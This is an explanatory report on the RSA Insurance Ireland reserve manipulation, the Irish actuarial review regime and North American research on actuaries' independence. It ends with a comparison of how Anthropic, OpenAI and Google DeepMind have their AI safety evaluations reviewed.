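RSA Insurance Ireland sold non-life insurance and belonged to the British group RSA. Under its procedures, an experienced claims handler estimated the cost of each large claim and recorded the figure on the claims database. The company used the database to calculate its technical reserves, the term Irish rules used for technical provisions before Solvency II.

From 2009 until October 2013, a group of managers kept some of the handlers' estimates off the database or delayed their entry. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Enforcement Action* (2018), they maintained a separate list showing the handler's estimate for each affected claim next to the lower figure on the database. They met often to discuss it and kept no record of the meetings. Insiders called the list the "NAMA List"; NAMA was the state agency that had taken over bad property loans from Irish banks.

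The Central Bank of Ireland (2025) found that the chief executive, Philip Smith, attended these meetings and frequently refused to approve the handlers' figures. On his instructions, much of the process took place only in face-to-face meetings and on paper.

Once the practice was discovered, the company had to increase its reserves as at 30 September 2013 to allow for 17 claims. The table shows four of the largest, in millions of euros.

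| Claim | Handler's estimate | Figure on the database | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 2 | 4.75 | 0.02 | 4.73 |
| Claim 9 | 5.00 | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Claim 6 | 2.70 | 0.02 | 2.68 |
| Claim 11 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.00 |
| The other 13 | 19.03 | 3.34 | 15.69 |
| All 17 | 36.18 | 6.88 | 29.30 |

Claim 6 arose from a serious motor accident. Its database entry was €20,001, the same figure as two other claims. This was probably the company's standard initial estimate, because the Central Bank found that several large claims had stayed at such an estimate even though Smith knew they would cost far more.

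The company had controls that should have prevented this. Only certain staff could approve large estimates, up to limits that varied by person, but these limits had no effect on estimates that were never entered. Handlers were also supposed to review all claims periodically, but some managers regularly kept the affected claims off the review lists. A separate database for large losses let users overwrite and delete records, and it had no link to the main one.

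The reinsurance team, however, received the correct figures. For the affected claims that had reinsurance, handlers separately gave the team their own, higher estimates to report to the reinsurers. RSA therefore held different figures for the same claim in two departments, and nobody compared them. The Central Bank of Ireland concluded that reconciling them could have exposed the practice earlier.

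The Central Bank's supervisors discovered the problem during a scheduled review, when they looked at a sample of large claims and noticed delays in raising the estimates. They told the company on 1 October 2013, and an internal audit uncovered the whole practice within about two weeks.

### Three sums that measure different things

The €29.3 million is the difference between the handlers' estimates and the figures in the database for the 17 claims. It excludes any effect the false figures had on estimates for other claims.

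Technical reserves were understated by a total of €78.2 million on 30 September 2013. The Central Bank also found irregularities in the finance department, and the amounts it lists add up to that total.

| Cause of the understatement | € million |
|---|---|
| The 17 large claims | 29.3 |
| Premiums treated as non-refundable without the necessary contract clause | 26.4 |
| A reduction for savings the company expected to make on claims | 9.2 |
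| Premiums on policies that were not yet in force | 5.8 |
| Unsupported adjustments to the claims reserve | 5.6 |
| Part of a levy wrongly carried forward from 2012 | 1.9 |
| Total | 78.2 |

The second item concerns the part of a premium that pays for future cover, which an insurer normally reserves. In 2010 RSA began selling some policies with a partly non-refundable premium, and it reserved less for them. It then reserved less for other policies too, although their contracts did not include the non-refundable clause. A reviewer would have had to read the policies to discover this, because claims data would not have shown it.

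The third sum is the money that the parent company put into its Irish subsidiary between 2013 and 2015. RTÉ reports €423 million, and Intelligent Insurer's *Former RSA Ireland CFO admits misconduct, agrees to fines and sanctions* (2017) reports around €400 million. Both connect the money with the shortfall in the subsidiary's balance sheet, but it is more than five times the understatement of reserves. The Central Bank says only that the under-reserving contributed to the need for capital. A company's capital needs also depend on its other losses, on legal requirements and on how much its owner wants it to hold, so this sum is a poor guide to the size of the manipulation.

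The under-reserving also inflated the company's reported profits for 2012. The Central Bank found no evidence that any policyholder had lost money, though some might have if the parent company had been unable or unwilling to pay.

### What the signing actuary knew

Martin Ryan became RSA Insurance Ireland's signing actuary in 2007 and its chief actuary in September 2011. He recommended the reserves to the company's reserving committee as chief actuary and certified them to the supervisor as signing actuary. He was also responsible for the pricing and capital teams.

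The fullest account of Ryan's conduct is the Central Bank of Ireland's *Prohibition Notice* (2022), a decision by Simon Sloan, a senior official. It rests largely on a statement of undisputed facts that Ryan signed in December 2020. Ryan knew about the under-reserving from 2009 and took part in meetings where managers discussed the list, so he did not need a statistical test to discover that the data were wrong.

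Ryan responded by adjusting the reserve for claims "incurred but not reported". This reserve covers accidents the insurer has not yet heard about and reported claims it knows too little about to estimate reliably. His adjustments took account of the understated claims, but he did not document the adjustments or report them through official channels.

He may have wanted a more accurate total. But the adjustments put money for known claims into a reserve meant mainly for unknown ones, so a director could not have learned from the accounts that the figures for the known claims were wrong. They also helped the managers continue the practice, and Sloan viewed them that way. Sloan gives no amounts, but the company still had to increase its reserves for the 17 claims in 2013, so the adjustments evidently had not closed the gap.

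Ryan already had duties that covered this situation. The Central Bank's 2008 guidance included requirements on whistle-blowing and on the accuracy, integrity and sufficiency of data. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland also had a standard for non-life reserves. Sloan does not list the specific checks that the guidance and the standard required, but Ryan did not need a check to learn what he had already heard in the meetings.

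In his defence, Ryan said he had not designed the practice and had raised concerns about it with senior managers. He described an oppressive workplace and believed he would lose his job if he reported the practice to RSA's management in Britain. He also said he had relied on the finance chief's data and assurance about the threshold above which an error was material.

Sloan accepted that Ryan had not designed the practice, and gave him some credit for raising concerns. But Ryan had not pursued them, and he could have gone to the parent group or, anonymously, to the Central Bank. Ryan pointed out that whistle-blowers had weaker legal protection at the time. Sloan agreed, but thought Ryan still had a duty to report. Sloan also faulted Ryan for accepting promotion while he knew about the practice.

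Sloan wrote that Ryan's knowledge of the practice should have warned him against becoming signing actuary, but Ryan had already held that post for about two years when the practice began. The criticism applies better to Ryan's appointment as chief actuary in 2011.

Ryan's reliance on the finance chief, Rory O'Connor, is the weakest part of the defence. O'Connor had attended the undocumented meetings himself, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Public statement relating to enforcement action against Rory O'Connor*. An actuary may reasonably accept a colleague's view of what is material when the two have different information, but here both men knew about the under-reserving.

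Sloan concluded that Ryan had failed to act honestly, ethically and with integrity, partly because he later made false statements to RSA's internal investigation in October 2013 and gave false and misleading information in 2016 when another insurer assessed whether he was fit to work for it.

### Sanctions from 2017 to 2025

The first penalties came from Britain, where O'Connor and Ryan belonged to professional bodies. The Financial Reporting Council's *Sanctions against former Chief Financial Officer and Actuaries of RSA Insurance Ireland* (2017) announced settlements with both men. O'Connor, whom RSA had already dismissed, accepted a £35,000 fine and a three-year exclusion from his accountancy institute. Ryan agreed not to hold a practising certificate for three years and to stay out of most regulated roles in Ireland. Insurance Times' *Fines and sanctions for ex-RSA Ireland executives*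 gives his fine as £101,500. The Financial Reporting Council reported that a second former actuary at the company also admitted misconduct and accepted sanctions.

That settlement described Ryan's signing of the opinions as incompetence and covered his failure to report the practice. The Central Bank later assessed his honesty as well, partly because of the false statements. It banned him from regulated roles for five years from August 2022, taking into account the three years he had already served.

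In December 2018 the Central Bank fined the company €3.5 million, which was the €5 million maximum that applied to the case, less a 30% discount for settling. The Central Bank concluded its case against O'Connor in 2020, having found that he had knowingly given it misleading financial information.

Smith settled last. The Central Bank of Ireland disqualified him from managing a financial firm for 13 years from 1 December 2025. It thought he also deserved a €120,000 fine, but the law forbids a fine likely to bankrupt someone, and it decided his finances ruled one out. The settlement ended a formal inquiry whose main hearing was due to start in January 2026, so nobody will test the evidence there, though Smith admitted his part in the company's breach.

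These sanctions show that a signed opinion makes it easier to hold an actuary to account afterwards, but they are much weaker evidence that signing one deters misconduct. Ryan signed four times, apparently because he feared losing his job more than a penalty that took years to come.

### Rules drafted before the discovery

Ireland had begun to tighten its rules before anyone uncovered the manipulation. The Central Bank published its proposals on 17 September 2013 (Barnett Waddingham, *Consultation Paper on Reserving and Pricing for Non-Life Insurers and Reinsurers (CP73)*, 2013), two weeks before it told RSA about the delays. *Consultation Paper 73* (Bradley and Claffey, 2013) quotes a May 2013 statement calling for lessons from Quinn Insurance, an Irish insurer that had gone into administration in 2010. In October the Central Bank told non-executive directors that the proposals drew on its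 experience of signing actuaries, their opinions and the involvement of boards (Central Bank of Ireland, *INED Breakfast Briefing*, 2013).

The RSA case was already public when the final rules came out in May 2014. It may have influenced their wording, but the rules contain no reference to it.

Much of the debate in between concerned how far an actuary should check data that other people prepared. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland argued in *Requirements for Reserving and Pricing for Non-Life Insurers and Reinsurers* (2013) that a signing actuary cannot be an expert in every part of the business and must rely on others, especially the head of claims. It wanted the head of claims to sign off the estimates formally. It also objected to a proposal that both the actuaries and the claims department should reconcile claims data, because this would duplicate work and blur who was responsible.

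The Society had a good point about expertise, since an experienced claims handler knows more than an actuary about what a particular spinal injury will cost. But the head of claims also works for the chief executive, and a formal sign-off would have helped at RSA only if the head of claims had been willing to refuse it.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reserving Requirements for Non-Life Insurers and Non-Life and Life Reinsurers* (2014) was stricter. It required signing actuaries to carry out their own comprehensive checks of the data rather than rely solely on colleagues' assurances. Insurers had to reconcile the data held by the claims and actuarial functions at least once a year, and internal auditors had to examine how the company prepared the data for the actuary. If the company did not resolve an actuary's material concern, it had to make sure the Central Bank was told. The requirements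 also introduced periodic review by a second actuary.

### The Irish regime since 2016

When Solvency II took effect, the Central Bank of Ireland kept several of these requirements alongside the European ones. The current version is the Bank's *Domestic Actuarial Regime and Related Governance Requirements under Solvency II* (2018).

Every insurer must appoint one person as head of actuarial function, who answers to the board for all the function's tasks. The Central Bank must approve the candidate first. When the Central Bank consulted on the regime, the Society of Actuaries in Ireland (2015) complained that the draft did not explicitly require an actuary to give the opinions. The final rules require the head to belong to a recognised actuarial association, although the Solvency II directive does not require this.

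The head must send the Central Bank a signed opinion every year, together with the insurer's annual figures. It states that the technical provisions comply in all material respects with Solvency II. More specifically, the head must confirm that:

- the calculation is reliable and adequate;
- the data are sufficient, appropriate, complete and accurate;
- the methods, models and assumptions are appropriate.

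The opinion must also disclose the main limitations and anything important that the head took on trust from others. In the opinions that Ryan signed before Solvency II, the actuary certified that the insurer's reserves were greater than the actuary's own best estimate. The signatory now certifies compliance with a body of rules and makes a more explicit commitment about the data.

The head must support the opinion with a longer report to the board. This report explains how the head assessed the data and methods, where experience differed from the assumptions, and how the insurer dealt with large claims. The head may combine it with the actuarial function's annual report under Solvency II. The Central Bank receives the supporting report only on request.

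Most insurers must also hire a second actuary, called the reviewing actuary, to examine the technical provisions, the opinion and the report. How often they must do this depends on the insurer's impact rating from the Central Bank, which reflects how much damage its failure could do to the economy and the public.

| Impact rating | Minimum frequency of review | May the reviewer come from the same corporate group? |
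|---|---|---|
| High | Every 2 years | No |
| Medium High | Every 3 years | Yes, if independent |
| Medium Low | Every 5 years | Yes, if independent |
| Low | No review required | |

Insurers without third-party business, or without motor, liability and financial guarantee business, can apply for exemption from most of the Irish rules.

The reviewing actuary must not be an employee of the insurer or have helped prepare the figures. If the insurer outsources the head's role or the calculation, the reviewer must come from a different firm. The reviewer may work for the firm that audits the accounts, as long as the two teams are properly separate. No firm may do more than three reviews in a row, which could still mean fifteen years for a Medium Low insurer. If the board cannot show that the reviewer is independent, the Central Bank can demand a different reviewer.

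The review need not repeat the whole calculation. The Society argued in 2013 that several best estimates would cause confusion and "spurious debate on differences", and that examining the judgements could work just as well. The present rules are a compromise under which the reviewer is expected to recalculate for important non-life business and must otherwise justify not doing so. The board must consider the report and should tell the Central Bank about any material issues and either its plan of action or its reasons for doing nothing.

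Some of the 2014 rules did not carry over to Solvency II. The 2018 text has no express requirement to reconcile claims data every year and no ban on relying solely on colleagues' assurances, and it omits the 2014 route for taking an actuary's unresolved concerns to the Central Bank. The general Solvency II duty to assess data still applies. In its *Guidance for (Re)Insurance Undertakings on the Head of Actuarial Function Role* (2016), the Central Bank of Ireland expects heads to make appropriate enquiries, disclose any material reliance on others and take serious concerns to the board, but not to duplicate other people's work. A head who followed this guidance at a company like RSA would have reported the problem to a board that included the chief executive.

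The same guidance is stricter about reinsurance. The head should consider all important letters and understandings as well as the contract, and the insurer should hand them over. This would cover a side letter like the one at Equitable Life if the insurer disclosed it.

### The first signed opinions

In 2017 the Central Bank of Ireland examined the opinions and supporting reports from a sample of 26 insurers. Its *Feedback on Actuarial Opinions on Technical Provisions and Actuarial Reports* (2017) rated the reports as generally of a high standard and compliant with the rules. Its criticisms were mostly about missing explanations.

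Some heads of actuarial function stated in the opinion that they had not materially relied on anyone else's work, but described many cases of such reliance in the report. A supervisor who read only the opinion would have greatly overestimated how much the actuary had checked. Many reports recommended improvements, but only three heads included a section for recommendations in the opinion.

Documentation of data checks was also inadequate. The Central Bank wanted heads to explain how far they had relied on others and what they had done themselves to be satisfied with the data. The better reports discussed whether the tests were suitable, and some heads had spot-checked other people's tests.

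Heads of actuarial function often judged something immaterial, but their reports rarely defined the threshold for materiality. This matters in light of Ryan's defence, because without a threshold a board cannot tell whether the actuary left out an error of €50,000 or €5 million, or who decided it was too small to mention. The Central Bank did not prescribe a threshold, but expected boards to discuss one.

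In its review, the Central Bank compared documents with the rules but did not test whether the figures later proved correct, so its praise for the reports is limited evidence that the checks behind them were good.

### The proposals of July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the Central Bank of Ireland proposed changes to the regime in Consultation Paper 171 (CP171), *Consultation on refinements to the domestic actuarial regime*. The consultation closed on 20 October, and a feedback statement will follow. The changes remain proposals until the Central Bank announces its decision.

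Insurers would have to send the supporting report and the second actuary's review to the Central Bank routinely, not just on request. The head of actuarial function would report directly to the board or one of its committees on actuarial matters. According to William Fry's *Central Bank Consults on Revised Domestic Actuarial Regime for Irish (Re)Insurers* (2026), lower-impact insurers could no longer use a reviewer from their own group. After a firm had done three consecutive reviews for an insurer, the insurer could not use it again until other firms had done at least three.

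Other changes would relax the rules. The head would no longer need to belong to an actuarial association, which would reverse the safeguard adopted after the Society's complaint in 2015. The Central Bank would also drop the rules on the head's experience and employment status, because its general vetting of senior staff covers them. Matheson's *FIG Top 5 at 5* (2026) reports that the Central Bank does not regard this as lowering its expectations. The head would stop giving a formal opinion on the insurer's assessment of its own risks and capital needs, but would still contribute to it.

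The Central Bank would no longer expect heads of actuarial function to comment on why the insurer bought its reinsurance or to suggest alternatives. That seems a loss, given what happened at Equitable Life. It bought reinsurance to reduce the effect of a reserving requirement, and an actuary who had to comment on the purpose would have found this harder to ignore.

KPMG's *Summary of Consultation Paper 171 on the Domestic Actuarial Regime* (2026) describes draft guidance that would require heads of actuarial function to comment on the breadth and robustness of the data checks. This would turn part of the 2017 feedback into formal guidance. Reviewing actuaries would recalculate the technical provisions for important non-life business. If the same reviewer returned for a second or third review, the board could agree to a narrower scope, but the review should still cover eight listed areas.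 William Fry adds that the Central Bank asked how technological change might affect such reviews.

### Which checks would have found the claims

Prior approval of the head of the actuarial function would probably not have stopped the manipulation at RSA. Approval checks a person's record and qualifications, and Ryan's misconduct began after he became signing actuary. The insurer that assessed him in 2016 still engaged him because he gave it false information. RSA already had a signed opinion, and that did not prevent the manipulation either. A longer report would not have helped much if the same person had written it and left out the same facts.

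The second actuary is the most promising of the Irish additions, because this person's career doesn't depend on the chief executive. If the Central Bank had rated RSA as High Impact, the present rules would have required at least one review in any two years, so the first could have come by 2011. But a recalculation alone might well have missed the problem. A reviewer working from the database would have taken €6.9 million as the claims handlers' estimate, when the handlers expected those claims to cost €36.2 million. An AI developer's reviewers would be in a similar position if staff had left the worst test results out of the file.

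Ryan's adjustments would have made the reserve for unreported claims larger than the usual methods would have produced, and a careful recalculation could have revealed the difference. If a reviewer had asked about it, Ryan would have had to reveal the list or invent an explanation. The reviewer might also have noticed large claims that stayed at €20,001 for a long time and then jumped, but large injury claims often change suddenly for honest reasons, such as a new medical report.

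Even the annual reconciliation that the Central Bank required in 2014 might not have worked. It compared the claims department's data with the actuaries' data, and at RSA both came from the same false database, so they would have agreed. A useful comparison needed a source that the managers had not altered, and the reinsurance team had one. The present rules do not expressly require a reviewing actuary to compare the claims database with the amounts reported to reinsurers, although a sensible reviewer could do so.

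Checking individual files would have been better still, because it doesn't depend on a claim having reinsurance. Suppose an insurer has 200 large claims, 17 of them understated. A random sample of 10 has about a 60% chance of including at least one understated claim, and a sample of 25 has about a 91% chance. The reviewer would have to choose the sample, because RSA's managers kept the affected claims off the company's own review lists. The reviewer would then have to ask each handler whether the figure on the database was the one they had recommended.

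This method is closest to what the supervisors did in 2013. The Irish rules make it possible, because the reviewing actuary must report how much access the insurer gave to its data and staff. But they don't require it, and a reviewer could comply by describing the company's data controls and recalculating from the database.

Finding the 17 claims would not have uncovered the other €48.9 million of the understatement. A second actuary would have had a good chance of noticing the €9.2 million reduction for expected savings and the €5.6 million of unsupported adjustments, because somebody had entered them by hand and should have been able to justify them. The premiums treated as non-refundable would have been harder to find without reading the contracts.

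CP171's most helpful proposal is to send the review to the Central Bank routinely, because supervisors could then see which files and staff the reviewer had consulted. Its proposal to allow narrower repeat reviews carries some risk. RSA's practice lasted more than four years, long enough for a reviewer on a two-year cycle to return, and a board that trusted the first review might have agreed to leave the claims files out of the second.

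## North American studies of actuaries' independence and reserve accuracy

A second actuary might have uncovered the false claims data at RSA, but one case can't show whether outside actuaries generally estimate reserves more accurately than employees do. Researchers in the United States and Canada have studied this question using the records of many insurers. Insurers in both countries need a signed actuarial opinion, as in Ireland, and they publish figures that let researchers compare past reserves with what the claims later cost.

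### The signed opinion

US states have required non-life insurers to have an appointed actuary certify their reserves since 1980, as Weiss, Cheng and Lin explain in *In-House Provision of Corporate Services* (2024). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2025), which writes model rules for the states, says the board must appoint the actuary. The actuary may be an employee or a consultant. The NAIC discussed requiring independence but required only disclosure of any relationship with the insurer. Since 1992, however, an accounting standard has called for an additional outside review if an employee certifies the reserves.

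In the US, actuaries usually recommend a range and managers pick the reserve, according to Eastman's *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors* (2017). The actuary gives an opinion on the managers' figure. In Canada, the appointed actuary values the liabilities, and the insurer must include that value in its annual return, according to *Appointed Actuary* (2023), a guideline from the federal supervisor, OSFI. Canadian managers therefore have less room to choose a convenient figure after the actuary's valuation.

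### Calculating a reserve error

A reserve error is an insurer's first estimate of its claims minus its estimate of the same claims some years later, usually five. A positive error means the insurer set aside too much. US insurers report the figures needed to calculate it in Schedule P of their annual statements. The table shows Nationwide Mutual's figures in millions of dollars, which Weiss and colleagues use as their example.

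| Year of the accidents | Estimate at the end of 2006 | Estimate at the end of 2011 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | 3,587.1 | 3,746.4 | −159.3 |
| 2002 | 5,956.8 | 5,933.3 | 23.5 |
| 2003 | 6,115.4 | 6,085.8 | 29.6 |
| 2004 | 6,339.4 | 6,263.2 | 76.2 |
| 2005 | 6,791.5 | 6,745.7 | 45.8 |
| 2006 | 7,073.9 | 6,919.3 | 154.7 |
| Total | 35,864.1 | 35,693.6 | 170.5 |

Both estimates include claims that Nationwide had already paid by 2006. These payments cancel out, so the difference between the estimates, about $170 million, is the error in the reserve. The total does not show that claims from the oldest accidents were underestimated by $159 million. Researchers usually divide the error by the company's assets to compare large and small insurers.

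The later figure is also partly an estimate. Insurers settle nearly all US motor liability claims within five years, but claims for diseases such as asbestosis can take much longer. The insurer itself estimates the unpaid amount, so the bias that lowered the first figure may also have lowered the second.

Reserve errors can also come from luck. In a case about the insurer Acuity, the US Tax Court held that a reserve was not unreasonable just because claims later cost less than expected, according to *Lessons for Insurers from US Tax Court Acuity Decision*, a consultancy's summary. Inflation and court awards can move the whole industry's claims in the same direction, whoever signs the actuarial opinions. In the sample that Weiss and colleagues studied, the average error went from −3.5% of assets for reserves set in 2001 to +3.5% for those set in 2007. Comparing insurers in the same year removes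 much of this shared luck.

### Which outside firm the actuary comes from

Gaver and Paterson (2001), in *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management*, examined the reserves that 465 US insurers set in 1993. Financially weak insurers tended to under-reserve, but this essentially disappeared when both the auditor and the actuary came from the Big Six, then the largest accounting firms. Actuaries from other outside firms had less effect. Gaver and Paterson suspected that actuaries at accounting firms worry more about the auditor's legal liability.

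They did not test that explanation, and one year of reserves is limited evidence for it. Weak insurers that wanted low reserves might also have avoided the strictest firms, or those firms might have turned them away. Either way, the firms would look effective without having changed any insurer's reserve.

### Employees and consultants

Kelly, Kleffner and Li (2012), in *Loss Reserves and the Employment Status of the Appointed Actuary*, compared Canadian insurers whose actuary was an employee with those that used a consultant. In data from 1995 to 2010, they found no systematic difference in the size or direction of loss reserve errors. They concluded that both groups of actuaries gave objective and unbiased estimates.

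This result is favorable to in-house actuaries, though a study can miss a difference that exists. In-house actuaries in Canada may also have had outside scrutiny for part of the period. The supervisor's guideline on appointed actuaries and their peer review is dated August 2003 in a copy circulated by FICOM, then British Columbia's financial regulator.

In the United States, Weiss and colleagues did find a difference between employed and outside actuaries, mostly at weak insurers. Their sample contains 7,455 annual observations of 962 insurers, covering reserves set from 1999 to 2010. An employee of the insurer signed the actuarial opinion in 28% of them. Weiss and colleagues classed an insurer as weak if it failed at least four of the twelve financial ratio tests that regulators use for screening. To make the comparison fairer, they matched 1,411 observations with an employed actuary to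 1,411 similar ones with an outside actuary.

The table compares the reserve errors of insurers whose actuary was an employee with those of similar insurers that used an outside actuary. A negative figure means the insurers with employee actuaries reserved less. The year 2002 matters because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act then tightened financial reporting by publicly traded companies.

| Type of insurer | Difference, as a percentage of assets |
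|---|---|
| Weak, unlisted | −3.0 |
| Healthy, unlisted | −0.3 |
| Weak, listed, before 2002 | +0.5 |
| Healthy, listed, before 2002 | −0.4 |
| Weak, listed, from 2002 | −1.0 |
| Healthy, listed, from 2002 | +0.3 |

The figures for listed insurers are sums of the study's separate estimates, some of which are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The figures in the first two rows are more certain. For an unlisted insurer with $100 million of assets, having an employee sign was associated with a reserve about $3 million lower if the insurer was weak and $300,000 lower if it was healthy.

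Lowering a reserve can make it more accurate. Healthy insurers in the matched sample over-reserved by 3.3% of assets on average, so a reduction of 0.3% would bring a typical one slightly closer to the right figure. Weak insurers under-reserved by 6.6% on average, so a further reduction would increase their error. The gap between the two groups is almost 10 percentage points, much larger than any difference in the table, so an insurer's financial condition was a better guide to its reserve error than who employed its actuary.

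The Canadian and American results may conflict less than they appear to. Weiss and colleagues found no difference in their full sample, but one emerged when they separated weak insurers from healthy ones. The same pattern could be hidden in a Canadian average.

### Why the difference may not come from independence

Insurers choose their actuaries, so a manager who wants low reserves could hire an employee who will agree to them. The data would then show low reserves where employees sign, but forcing this manager to use a consultant might only lead them to look for a lenient one. Matching can't solve this problem because it works only on characteristics in the data, such as size and lines of business. Even after matching, the insurers with employed actuaries were somewhat larger and bought less reinsurance.

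Eastman notes that under-reserving improves eight of the twelve ratios used to divide insurers into weak and healthy, so an insurer could enter the healthy group by underestimating its claims. Weiss and colleagues also left out insurers whose original estimate differed from the revised one by more than 50%, as earlier researchers had done. This keeps a few extreme results from dominating the averages, but it may remove some of the worst manipulation.

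Bisco, McCullough and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of monitor choice on insurer loss reserves*, tried to account for selection by modelling how insurers choose their auditor and actuary. After this adjustment, using an employed actuary was still associated with "higher reserve errors", as was using the same large accounting firm for both roles. Having a large firm as auditor was associated with lower errors.

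This supports the view that the choice of actuary is informative, but it doesn't clearly confirm the American finding of lower reserves. Researchers use different sign conventions for reserve errors, so a "higher" error can mean a larger reserve, a smaller one or a less accurate one. If it means a larger reserve here, Bisco and colleagues' finding would contradict that of Weiss and colleagues.

### Actuaries who help run the company

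Some employed actuaries are also officers of the insurer and take part in its management decisions. This is a milder version of Roy Ranson's position at Equitable Life. *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion* (Kamiya and Milidonis, 2018) compared these actuaries with other employed actuaries at US insurers, using data from 2007 to 2014. It measured reserve errors over five years, so the reserves it studied date from 2007 to 2009.

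Both groups over-reserved on average, with an average error of 1.02 for officers and 2.19 for the others. But officers under-reserved more often, and the differences between the groups followed the insurers' incentives to save tax and manage earnings. Kamiya and Milidonis concluded that managers' interests had prevailed over the actuaries' independence. The study includes no outside actuaries, so it can't show whether a consultant would have done better than either group. Its three years of reserves also coincide with the financial crisis, which may have strengthened the insurers' incentives.

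Actuaries' bonuses may also affect reserve accuracy. Eastman examined pay at 168 insurers and insurance groups from 2003 to 2005, when the actuaries in the sample received an average of 20% of their pay as a bonus. Listed insurers tended to under-reserve more when bonuses made up a larger share of the actuary's pay. Eastman found no clear relation at mutual or privately owned insurers. The pay data covered only top executives and a few other highly paid employees, so they missed many actuaries, and the sample was too small to analyse each type of company separately. The result is still a reason to look closely at the new European rule that reduces bonuses when an insurer performs badly.

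### Whether insurers shift reserves despite the opinion

The evidence for tax motives is fairly consistent. An insurer that overestimates its claims reports less profit now and pays tax later. In Weiss and colleagues' matched sample, insurers paying income tax had reserve errors higher by 0.6% to 0.7% of assets. KeAi's *Strategic Reserve Management in Property & Casualty Insurance* (2025) summarises a study by Goh, Kamiya and Lou, who found that tax and capital rules also affect how insurers spread their errors across lines of business. General caution would not easily explain that pattern, because the tax advantage differs between lines.

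Weak insurers have the opposite incentive, and Eastman found signs of it in 18,680 annual observations from 1992 to 2008. An insurer's reserve was lower by about 0.4% to 0.7% of assets for each step its financial strength rating was below its estimated target. Insurers above their target showed no such adjustment. Among insurers selling mainly to businesses, under-reserving was not statistically detectable when both the auditor and the actuary came from the Big Four accounting firms. This last result agrees with Gaver and Paterson, though several of the estimates behind it were imprecise.

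Eastman reviews research on managers' pay, including a study in which Eckles and Halek found that executives tended to under-reserve when this could raise their bonus, and to over-reserve when the bonus was out of reach or already at its maximum.

Other studies cast doubt on some of these motives. Grace and Leverty (2012), in *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, confirmed that weak insurers under-reserve more than others, but doubted that they do it to avoid supervision. They found that many earlier conclusions depended on testing one motive at a time and on how the researchers defined the error. *Do Firms Issuing Equity Manage their Earnings?* examined 80 initial public offerings and 116 later share sales between 1985 and 1997. It found no sign that insurers had manipulated reserves beforehand, although a company selling shares has an obvious reason to look profitable. Kelly and colleagues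 found no strong evidence of deliberate misstatement in Canada.

The claim that managers use reserves to smooth profits from year to year is harder to test. *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk* (2014) notes that earlier studies gave it only limited support and that the usual measures rely on hindsight. Weiss and colleagues, for instance, compare the reserve error with profit after removing that error. Managers could not have known this profit figure at the time, and it may be related to the error partly because the error is used to calculate it.

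Supervisors' examinations may also change reserves. Insurers reported more conservative reserves after examinations required by US states, according to Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022), a summary of work by Reddic, Bisco and Booker. More conservative reserves are not necessarily more accurate, and neither are the lower reserves at healthy insurers with employed actuaries.

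### In-house and outside reviewers

There seems to be no comparable study of how the Solvency II actuarial function affects the accuracy of reserves. Such a study would be difficult because insurers across the EU had to adopt the function at the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Five-year errors for the first reserves under the regime also became available only around 2021. The North American results are not a substitute, because they concern who signs an opinion, whereas the actuarial function coordinates the calculation and reports to the board.

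The American figures give some support for using outside reviewers at weak, unlisted insurers, where reserves were lower by 3% of assets when an employee signed off on them. At healthy insurers the difference was about a tenth of that and may even have favoured the employees. The Canadian study found no difference. These findings don't establish that independence caused the gap, but they give anyone choosing between in-house and outside reviewers of AI evaluations a reason to ask first how much pressure the company is under.

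## How AI developers' evaluations are reviewed today

American and Canadian insurers must have a named actuary sign an opinion on their reserves, so researchers could compare the signatories. AI developers have no such rule, and each decides who checks its evaluations. Twelve have described their arrangements in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company will test for and respond to catastrophic risks.

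The table shows what three leading developers promise. It draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Its own experts, and outsiders where appropriate | Its own staff, and some outsiders | Its own staff, and some outsiders |
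| Who challenges the results | Colleagues invited to comment | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | A corporate governance body |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | The same governance body |
| What the board sees | The report, the comments and the decision, after approval | Whatever its safety committee asks for | Not specified |

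Evidence that the companies keep these promises is less complete, and comes mostly from the reports they publish with new models and from the outside testers they give access to.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts assess the risks and write a draft. The company then asks other staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

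The board receives the staff comments along with the report, so its directors get more information than Equitable Life's did. The comments also go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. But the policy doesn't specify which staff comment, what evidence they may see, or whether they may have worked on the tests. The staff also can't send their comments directly to the board, because the chief executive and the officer pass them on.

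The officer is not an independent checker either, because the same person approves release decisions, interprets the policy and receives complaints about violations. Staff can complain to another executive instead, and they must be able to take a complaint about the officer to at least one director.

The board normally hears about a decision only after the two executives have made it. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if the company justifies its decision largely on the grounds that other developers' models already create similar risks. If Anthropic releases a model between two Risk Reports that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it promises a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not expressly require this analysis to go through the same steps.

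Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. A low estimate of a model's abilities can therefore exempt the company from an outside check of that estimate, much as a low estimate of claims can help an EU insurer qualify for looser rules on separating its key functions. The Trust can limit this problem by requesting a review. It gained that power in April 2026, along with the right to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy.

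Some of the promised reviewing has happened. Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, then examined the section on AI systems that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material Anthropic gave METR, including five passages missing from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of an internal review of the report. The draft shows that someone inside Anthropic reviewed the report, but its existence doesn't show how rigorous that review was.

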